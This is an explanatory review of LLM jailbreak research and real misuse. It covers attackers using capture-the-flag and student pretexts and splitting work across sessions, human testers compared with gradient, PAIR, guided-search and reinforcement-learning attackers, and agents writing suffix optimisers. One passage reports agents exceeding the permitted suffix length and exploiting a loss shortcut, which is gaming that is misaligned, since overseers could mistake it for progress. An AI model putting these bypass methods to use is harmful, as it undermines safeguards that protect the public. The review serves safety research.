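Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes simpler deceptions. In one case, a China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking, and Gemini gave it information that could help exploit the system. The group later used the same excuse when asking about phishing and about web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server.

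Gemini had refused before the group used this pretext, which is unusually clear evidence that the pretext worked. Google notes that the questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them. Such a pretext is hard to detect even with a classifier that analyses meaning, because an honest user might send almost the same text.

An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help developing its own malware, claiming to be a student working on a final university project or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google's account is unclear about how often these pretexts worked. The group also pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

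Jailbreaks copied from public prompts achieved less. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes the jailbreak attempts it covers as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen only a "handful" of these. In one, a government-backed group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added instructions for encoding text from a file and writing it to a program. Gemini supplied code for converting one common encoding to another, then refused to provide the same code in a different scripting language. The group gained very little, because such a conversion is a routine programming task. The public jailbreak that FAR.AI later tested on DeepSeek worked far better, but that model had weaker safeguards.

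The methods had changed little by May 2026, when Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group searching for flaws in router software that told Gemini to act as a security expert. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen to get instructions on where to tap. Its built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters. The developers wrote this prompt in ordinary language, although a gibberish string would have been just as convenient if it worked, because the malware sends the prompt automatically and nobody has to understand or retype it.

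### Splitting up the work

Microsoft's investigators have seen attackers try methods such as rewording requests and spreading instructions over several interactions, according to *AI as tradecraft* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several cases of this kind.

| User | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Divided the project into ordinary web-development tasks | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent on the divided work. The user built phishing pages and spyware. |
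| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Concealed the purpose and spread the work across sessions | The safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group developed guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. |
| Developer of a Chinese anti-torpedo system | Posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector | Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. |
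| User linked to a Chinese police academy | Asked again after a refusal | Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. |

The first two cases don't fit well into a comparison of readable and gibberish prompts. An investigator could read every message and find nothing wrong until they put the messages together. Neither a perplexity filter nor a safety classifier that judged each exchange separately would catch this. Defenders need to connect activity across sessions and accounts, which is harder when users rotate between many accounts. The Iranian developer used free accounts registered under 16 organisations.

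### No recorded use of a gradient-optimised string

These two Anthropic reports and Google's May 2026 report document no real misuse involving a gradient-optimised string. The jailbreak methods described above from Google's earlier reports and from Microsoft also use ordinary language.

The recorded case closest to an automated search is in Anthropic's September report. An AI lab wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model, so it sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Black-box optimisation also works by trying many prompts and keeping the best, but Anthropic does not mention gradients or gibberish. The lab was also trying to copy a model's abilities, not to obtain instructions for causing harm.

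Attackers have good reasons to prefer plain language. If a short lie is enough, they have little reason to build anything more complicated. They also can't compute gradients on Claude or Gemini, and transfer from open models has become less reliable. A cover story may also suit long operations better. The original suffix search targets only the opening of one reply, whereas an AI agent breaking into a network has to keep complying through thousands of steps. An attacker's claim to be testing a client's security supplies a reason for every step.

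### What the companies can miss

Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The absence of optimised strings is therefore probably more informative than it would be in a random sample, because a criminal group's use of one would have been novel enough to report.

Only about ten of the cases include a useful description of the deception. Even if those ten were a random sample, they would be too few to rule out fairly common use of optimised strings. If a quarter of attackers used them, the chance of seeing none in ten cases would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

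In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They sorted the activity by hacking technique, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, not by type of jailbreak, so their results don't show which type was used. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The same problem would affect any count of jailbreak methods, since a company finds more of whatever its systems are good at detecting.

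An investigator reading an account's messages would probably notice a gibberish suffix, but might not notice that an optimiser had produced a fluent prompt, because the company sees the text and not how someone found it. The reports are therefore better evidence that attackers use readable prompts than that people write all of those prompts by hand.

Some traffic is also difficult to trace. Attackers use stolen access keys, so their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. According to Google, they also use software that pools several accounts behind a single connection, which can hide each account's pattern of use. One platform that Anthropic investigated served life-science researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable. It reached the model through a service that did not retain the content of its requests, so any jailbreaks sent this way would be much harder to study afterwards.

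Companies may also withhold what they know, since publishing a working jailbreak would help others use it. Anthropic says its September report includes only a small sample of the techniques that labs used to extract Claude's reasoning. Misuse reports can omit jailbreaks that researchers find before criminals do, such as the Fable 5 bypass found by Amazon researchers.

Definitions vary even within one company. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups. Three months earlier, it had described such groups using false pretexts on Gemini, so it evidently did not count a pretext as a direct attack. In May it classified expert personas as "LLM Jailbreak". But people also ask models to act as experts to get better answers, and Google's router example doesn't show that Gemini would have refused without the persona. A count of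 jailbreaks could change a lot with the definition, even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

### Help without a jailbreak

Some misuse requires no jailbreak. In June 2025 Google found that the Russian government-backed group APT28 was using malware against Ukraine that queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight language model, through the hosting service Hugging Face. The malware's prompts requested commands to collect system information and copy documents, with no false identity or other disguise. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations.

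Everyday fraud may not need a jailbreak, because a friendly message or a translated social media post can help a scammer without containing anything that a model would normally refuse to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less prone to error. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert influence campaigns.

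Attackers can often switch to another model when one refuses. The platform for life-science researchers did this automatically, sending biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic does not accuse the researchers of intending harm, but a malicious user could do the same. Its report also describes Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was trying to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its cyber safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's model, which it considered less well protected.

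Someone with a model's weights can go further and cheaply remove its tendency to refuse, as Arditi and colleagues did. None of the cases above clearly involves a model altered in this way, but that is only weak evidence that attackers don't use such models, because no AI company would have a record of what a model did on an attacker's own computers. A consultant who worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a mass-surveillance platform. The finished system runs on local models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant's account, it stopped the design work but not the platform.

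If an open model can do a task well enough, neither a readable jailbreak nor an optimised string adds much to the danger. Jailbreaks matter most when models with safeguards are better than the alternatives, and many attackers evidently think they are. Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen access to leading models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It also tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed.

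## Human testers, optimisers and AI attackers compared

Attackers in the recorded cases chose plain language, which may not be the most effective method. Researchers have compared methods by testing people and programs against the same defences. People did much better than the automated attacks of 2024, but newer programs that write readable prompts have come closer to matching human performance.

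### People against six automated attacks

An early comparison comes from Scale AI, a company that tests other developers' models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used 240 harmful requests to test four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. One defence, RR, disrupts the internal activations that lead to harmful output. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth version, Cygnet, is a closed model from the security company Gray Swan AI.

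The testers typed messages into a chat. They could not see the model's weights or probabilities, or write the start of its answer. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. A second tester started over if the first got only a partial answer, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. Most were experienced, having tested at least three leading models before release. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

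| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The automated results for Cygnet come from its developers' own paper and may reflect different settings.

Readability does not explain why people did so much better, because PAIR's prompts, which are also readable, did slightly better than GCG's gibberish against two defences and worse against a third. A perplexity filter does not explain GCG's weaker results either, because Li and colleagues did not use one.

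Conversation probably mattered more. Every automated attack sent a single message, whereas about 92% of people's successes took more than one. People could also change tactics when they saw how a defence behaved, while the automated attacks ran with their default settings. For example, RR made the model produce gibberish when certain words came up, and testers learned to avoid those words. A tactic that worked well on Cygnet almost always failed on LAT, so testers tried others.

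Automated test results were also a poor predictor of how often human testers would succeed. Cygnet seemed stronger than RR in automated tests, but human testers broke Cygnet more often than RR.

In a separate experiment, the testers tried to recover biological knowledge that the researchers had trained a model to forget. They had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to get answers in 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and let them spend 240 hours in total on 43 questions. They succeeded more often than the six automated attacks combined, by 25.6 percentage points, but less often than they had against any defence in the main test. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks require knowledge of the subject as well as skill at jailbreaking.

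### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers test defences with attacks that are too weak. Researchers usually try a fixed list of old prompts or run an existing optimiser unchanged, while a determined attacker studies the defence and adapts. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

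The study used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient search:** the GCG algorithm from 2023.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well.
- **Guided search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, using the target's replies and a second model's ratings as feedback.
- **People:** more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

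The team chose the automated attack that it expected to work best against each defence. The table gives the main results.

| Type of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Guided search | 95% or more |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | RPO | Gradient search | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
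| | MetaSecAlign | Guided search | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Guided search | 90% to 94% |
| | PIGuard | Guided search | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Guided search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

The learning attacker succeeded in every case against the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel. The guided search did less well when the underlying model was GPT-5 Mini, succeeding 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

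Nasr and colleagues tested gradient search only once, and it did well, almost matching reinforcement learning. They still describe current gradient attacks as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. They base this advice mainly on earlier research, since gradient search did not fail in their own test.

The human testers succeeded in every scenario they attempted, but all of these were prompt injections, in which they planted text to make an AI assistant take an action its user had not requested. The study never tested people and gradient search against the same defence, so it does not show which is better at jailbreaking.

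The most direct comparison tested people and guided search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A program could therefore perform about as well as a capable individual, but not as well as many people combined.

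Automated attacks on jailbreak defences also seem to have improved since the Scale AI study. In 2024, Li and colleagues' human testers unlocked 51.7% of requests against Circuit Breakers, which the study calls RR, while six automated attacks together unlocked 8.3%. The learning attacker of 2025 reached 100% against the same technique. The two studies scored replies differently, and the learning attacker's score used the model's probabilities for a harmful answer, which Scale AI's testers could not see. Even so, much of the 2024 gap between human and automated attacks was due to the weakness of the automated attacks tested.

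The published examples from the learning attacker and the guided search are readable. One presents a harmful request as material for a spy thriller, and others look like office notices about a required procedure. Detectors often missed the notices because little in them was obviously harmful. Making a detector stricter would block more legitimate text, and existing detectors already considerably disrupted ordinary work. With PIGuard switched on, an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. These results support the claim that readable attacks are hard to detect, even for classifiers trained on examples of attacks, although the evidence comes from prompt injection.

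### Why gradients help less with text than with images

Image-recognition researchers had good reason to expect more from gradients, because simple gradient algorithms break defended image classifiers far more reliably than people can. According to Nasr and colleagues, when these researchers turned to language models, they treated the problem as a similar one, but the resulting attacks were slow, compute-intensive and sensitive to their settings.

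The difference comes largely from the size of the smallest possible change, because the error in a gradient's estimate grows roughly with the square of that size. An image attacker can take tiny steps and recompute the gradient after each one, and every intermediate image is a valid input. Swapping one token for another is a single large step, with no valid text in between.

Some methods adjust the embeddings continuously and then convert them to real tokens. But the nearest real token may be too far from the optimised embedding to have the same effect. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

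People's advantage is that they can often guess from a refusal what caused it and try another explanation. A language model can do the same. But nobody can look at a photograph and tell which pixels to alter by 1% to fool a classifier.

### Unequal budgets, access and scoring

The attackers in these studies worked under very different conditions.

| Attacker | What it could see | Effort for each task | Who or what judged success |
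|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's testers | Replies in a chat | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Two people and GPT-4o |
| GCG in the same study | The model's weights | Default settings | One person and GPT-4o |
| Competition entrants | The assistant's reasoning and actions | Many people, with repeated attempts | Automatic check, with appeals to human judges |
| Guided search | Replies and any detector's confidence score | Up to 800 queries | Automatic check |
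| Reinforcement learning | Replies and the probability of the target text | 32 sessions of five attempts | A score designed for each defence, with manual checks |

The number of attackers matters a great deal when one success is enough. If each of n people has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. A crowd can therefore score close to 100% even if nearly everyone in it fails. Most of the competition's submissions did fail, with success rates across the defended challenges ranging from almost zero to 44%.

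That share is not a fair measure of human ability either. Beginners and people who repeatedly submitted the same prompt lowered it, and prizes for the shortest successful prompt encouraged entrants to keep submitting after they had succeeded. On some models, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

The guided search ran only once per scenario. If all scenarios were equally hard, a second independent run would have raised its success rate from 69% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some scenarios were harder than others.

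Comparing attacks at equal budgets might also change the ranking in favour of automated attacks, because Li and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more. But a real attacker usually wants a few answers, not 240, and can spend much longer than 30 minutes on each. Scale AI's scoring was also harder on the human testers, since GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Li and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that people are better attackers than programs.

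### Models that attack other models

PAIR, introduced in 2023, showed how a language model could do the work of a human tester. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and instructions that suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply to determine whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the reply and score and writes another prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

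According to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, PAIR needed far fewer resources than GCG. On average, each successful jailbreak of Vicuna-13B took 10 queries and 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. GCG used about 256,000 queries, nearly two hours and 72 gigabytes of graphics memory. PAIR also worked through ordinary commercial interfaces, with success rates of 51% on GPT-3.5, 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro. It did poorly on models with stronger safety training, succeeding 4% of the time on Llama-2 and never on Claude 2.

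The researchers also tested ten popular handwritten templates, which succeeded on average 56% of the time on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. Choosing ten of the most successful templates favoured the human-written attacks, but each template had one try per request, while PAIR had up to 90.

PAIR succeeded more by varying its attempts than by refining them. It usually ran 30 separate attempts of up to three rounds each, and was most likely to succeed in the first or second round. Role-play alone was enough for 82 of the 88 requests that it got Vicuna to fulfil.

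Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave the attacker two further advantages. They used reasoning models, which can plan in text that the target does not see, and let each attack run for ten turns of conversation. Four attackers tried to get nine target models to answer 70 harmful requests. Three models rated the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Two of the raters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker.

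The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, which is easy to misread. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. Individual models varied widely:

| Attacker | Requests unlocked on any target | Target | Requests unlocked by any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
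| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The rows do not pair attackers with targets. The choice of target mattered as much as the choice of attacker, and a method that nearly always succeeded against one model almost never worked against another.

Two control tests suggest that both the conversation and the attacker's reasoning helped. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, acted as the attacker with the same instructions, 4 of 900 replies (0.4%) got the top score. With reasoning models as attackers, the share ranged from 2.3% to 7.9%, depending on the subject. But this is weak evidence that reasoning made the difference, because the comparison used only one non-reasoning model and the models also differ in other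 ways.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become an inexpensive activity "accessible to non-experts". Their experiment gives better evidence for the low cost than for the accessibility. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not work, so the researchers gave the AI attackers detailed instructions, refined through extensive testing, that suggested persuasive strategies. The attackers mostly used those strategies and added little of their own. The instructions remain unpublished, and no beginners took part. But if someone published an equally good set, beginners could copy it just as they copy a handwritten jailbreak.

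An attacker model must also comply with the instruction to attack. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on safety grounds once it recognised a successful jailbreak. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or switched to preventing the jailbreak. In the PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 had a 69% success rate against Vicuna, compared with 88% for the smaller open model Mixtral, and the researchers suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training was partly responsible. Developers can therefore make their models less useful for attacking others, but an attacker can choose a model that complies.

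A simple defence worked well in a small test. The researchers added a reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had encouraged harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 attack messages then got a top-scoring reply. They did not test whether the reminder also made the target refuse harmless requests, or whether an attacker could adapt to it.

The study did not compare AI attackers with people or gradient search. It also could not confirm that every dangerous-looking answer was accurate.

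### AI agents that design optimisers

AI can also improve gradient-based attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote programs that used gradients to search for adversarial suffixes. Each agent started with the code and results of more than 30 earlier methods. It proposed a variant, wrote the code, ran it on a computing cluster and used the result to plan the next one. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran for about 100 rounds.

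One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The attack had to make it label a harmful message as safe. The agents developed their programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested the results on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The best programs from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of these, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

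These figures show how often the attack fooled the classifier. Someone attacking a service would still have to get a harmful answer from the model behind it. But the result shows that a meaningless suffix can fool a classifier that judges content when the attacker has its weights.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of the MetaSecAlign defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The task was to make the model output one chosen word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' best programs succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after conventional tuning. The agents had developed these programs on three smaller, unrelated models, with random token sequences as the desired output. The search method transferred to the new target, but the program still needed that model's weights to compute each suffix.

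Against the same defence, guided search had reached 96% with readable text. That test required the model to take unauthorised actions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, neither kind of text had a clear advantage against this defence once attackers used a strong search.

The agents depended heavily on earlier human research. In one experiment, the researchers removed the library and left the agents with only GCG and internet access. The table shows the lowest loss each agent reached when trying to force random output from Qwen2.5-7B, where a lower loss means a better optimiser.

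| Agent | With the library | With only GCG and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The strongest earlier method had a loss of 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after conventional tuning. Without the library, Claude's program beat the untuned version but not the tuned one, and GPT-5.5's was worse than both. The experiment did not measure attack success, so it is unclear how far the 80% and 100% rates would have fallen.

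Even with the library, the agents mostly combined known techniques and adjusted settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. *Claudini* suggests that the experimental setup may have limited the agents, because they could learn only from complete attack runs. Researchers often compare attacks at their default settings, so the large gains from tuning suggest that gradient search had looked weaker than it was.

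The agents also needed supervision. When one ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the permitted suffix length and searched for random starting points that happened to work well. Another found a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better optimiser, and the researchers told it to stop. Someone who didn't understand the task could have mistaken either result for progress.

### How automation changes the skill required

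AI attackers reduce the skill needed for both kinds of jailbreak, but different obstacles remain for each. To produce readable prompts, a person needs an attacker model, access to the target and instructions that work. For gradient-optimised strings, an agent can do much of the programming and experimentation, but it can't supply the weights of a closed model. *Claudini* also used a computing cluster. Its tests on the safety classifier allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack, which would take about 33 minutes on a processor that sustained 150 trillion operations a second. This much computation is affordable, but it is far more than PAIR needed.

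Publishing the code may spread the ability to find optimised strings more than the agents themselves do. The *Claudini* programs are public, so other people can run them without repeating the research. Users still need suitable hardware and enough skill to adapt the code to a new model.

Automation also weakens one of the main advantages of readable prompts: people can repair them by rewording. A program can do the rewording, as Yu and colleagues showed with their participants' failed prompts. Another program can compute a new suffix when a company blocks the old one. Either way, the user no longer has to understand why the attack stopped working.

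When the attacker has the weights, optimised strings may have one advantage: the search runs on the attacker's own computers, so the company sees nothing until someone uses the finished string. PAIR and guided search send the target dozens or hundreds of suspicious prompts, which gives a commercial service a chance to notice the pattern and close the account. If the model is closed, the advantage shifts to PAIR and guided search, because a gradient search must then rely on a string that transfers from another model.

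None of these studies gave the tools to beginners, so they can't show how much of the skill gap remains in practice. For a closed commercial model, the evidence suggests that AI-written readable prompts are much easier to use, because limited access still hinders gradient search even when the attacker doesn't need expertise. For an open model, the gap matters less, since someone with the weights can remove its refusals directly and needs neither kind of jailbreak.

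## Whether a jailbreak adds capability or only lowers the skill needed

A jailbreak only changes whether a model will use its existing abilities on a request it would otherwise refuse. It can't give the model knowledge or skills that it never acquired, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. An attacker can paste documents into the prompt, but only ones they already have.

This supports the sceptics' view that readable jailbreaks mainly lower the skill needed. Whether that is reassuring depends on which comparison the sceptics are making.

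### Three baselines

"New capability" can mean new compared with any of three things.

| Baseline | What it includes | When a jailbreak adds something |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The same model with no safeguards | Never. At best, the jailbroken model performs equally well |
| Public tools | Search engines, published software and freely available models | When the guarded model is better than all of these |
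| The attacker | What this person could do alone | When the person lacks skills that the model can replace |

Suppose that a model completes 80% of a set of tasks without safeguards and 70% when jailbroken. The best freely available model completes 60%, an expert working alone 65% and a novice working alone 5%. The jailbroken model then scores 10 percentage points below the same model without safeguards, 10 above the best freely available model, 5 above the expert and 65 above the novice. The claims that this jailbreak adds nothing and that it adds a great deal can therefore both be right, depending on the baseline.

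The 65-point gain applies only to a novice who can use the model's answers and would otherwise have worked alone. A novice who could have used the free model gains only 10 points from the jailbreak, the same as anyone else.

Anthropic's severity scale scores capability gain against the second baseline. Most laboratory research on jailbreaks uses the first, because it requires no attackers and no judgement about what the public can already find.

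### Accuracy lost under a jailbreak

Few people can judge whether a jailbroken model gives good instructions for a weapon, so *The Jailbreak Tax* used questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and made models refuse them. The researchers instructed some models to refuse the topic and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, which its existing safety training made it refuse. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers.

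jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The second accuracy figure covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not raise the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. On this test, the tax from PAIR reached as much as 91%, which would leave the model solving about 8% of the problems it answered.

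The eight attacks reduced the models' accuracy by very different amounts. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with up to 200 examples of a model answering forbidden questions, preserved most of the accuracy, as did retraining the model to answer. A plain instruction cancelling the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the models had kept their abilities and that the other attacks caused the losses. TAP, a relative of PAIR, greatly reduced accuracy even though the researchers told its attacker model not to change the core of each question. GCG got answers to the mathematics problems about as often as TAP but reduced accuracy much less.

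These results suggest that a gibberish suffix could produce more harmful answers than a readable prompt. But many-shot prompts are also readable, and they were among the attacks that degraded the model's answers least. The degradation depended more on how much an attack changed the request or its context than on whether a person could read it.

The success rate was also a poor guide to the quality of the answers. PAIR and TAP each got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model gave detailed working but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. Such errors hinder novices more than experts, who are more likely to notice them.

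### Stronger models lose less

Anthropic researchers tested newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, most of them about biology. Outside testers had developed most of the jailbreaks to attack real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

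On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
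| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the cloning questions, which become extremely long when encoded in a cipher. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about 3.5% on average. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

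The loss in performance also depended on the type of jailbreak. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any model. Role-play and false instructions substantially reduced Haiku 4.5's performance, but every stronger model lost less than 10%. Ciphers caused the largest losses, because the model has to decode the question before answering it. Strong models handled simple ciphers such as Morse code with little loss, but a few elaborate ones remained difficult for every model.

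A jailbreak's length was a good predictor of how much it reduced a model's accuracy. The rank correlation between tokens added and accuracy lost was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always reduced accuracy more. Perplexity added no useful information once the researchers accounted for length, so odd-looking text did not in itself make a model less capable. Some of the longest ciphers replace letters with repetitive symbols that a model can easily predict, while some high-perplexity jailbreaks are short.

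These results don't support the idea that readable jailbreaks produce more harmful answers than gibberish ones. Strong models kept most of their accuracy under both kinds.

The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found similarly high losses for most attacks. Size may have been a poor measure of ability in that test, since the two larger models solved 93.9% and 95.1% of the school problems before any jailbreak. The studies also used different attacks. Anthropic's researchers used fixed templates and ciphers, and did not test PAIR or TAP, the readable attacks that caused some of the largest losses in the 2025 tests. The small losses they found may not apply to prompts that a language model rewrites for each request.

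### Getting through with accuracy intact

A jailbreak that preserves the model's accuracy is of little use to an attacker if the safeguards block the request. The Anthropic researchers measured accuracy separately from evasion, and most of their 28 jailbreaks did not get past the company's current classifiers. When they tested evasion with 25 harmful biology prompts, complex ciphers often got through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A readable template from professional testers did better, evading the safeguards 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and reducing accuracy by 10% to 14%. Machine-optimised prefixes passed the deployed classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

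The UK AI Security Institute reports similar results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and these jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as a comparable model without safeguards would provide. But finding one had become harder. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model, while experts needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack on another released six months later. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. So better safeguards can raise the skill required to find a jailbreak even when they don't reduce the quality of the information it extracts.

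Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the Anthropic researchers applied nine jailbreaks to an AI agent that searched the web and delegated work to other agents. Its average score fell by 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question benchmarks. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to agents themselves, and thought a more skilled attacker might lose less performance. If the larger loss holds up, it would hinder someone who wants a model to carry out a whole project more than someone who wants a few answers.

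### Novices in a laboratory

An accurate answer increases danger only if it helps someone do what they otherwise could not. Researchers call this uplift and measure it by giving some people an AI model and others only the usual tools:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that imitated steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested roughly what a successful jailbreak would have given a novice in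 mid-2025.

Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

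The result does not rule out a meaningful effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though help with the early steps is of limited use to someone who gets stuck on a harder one later.

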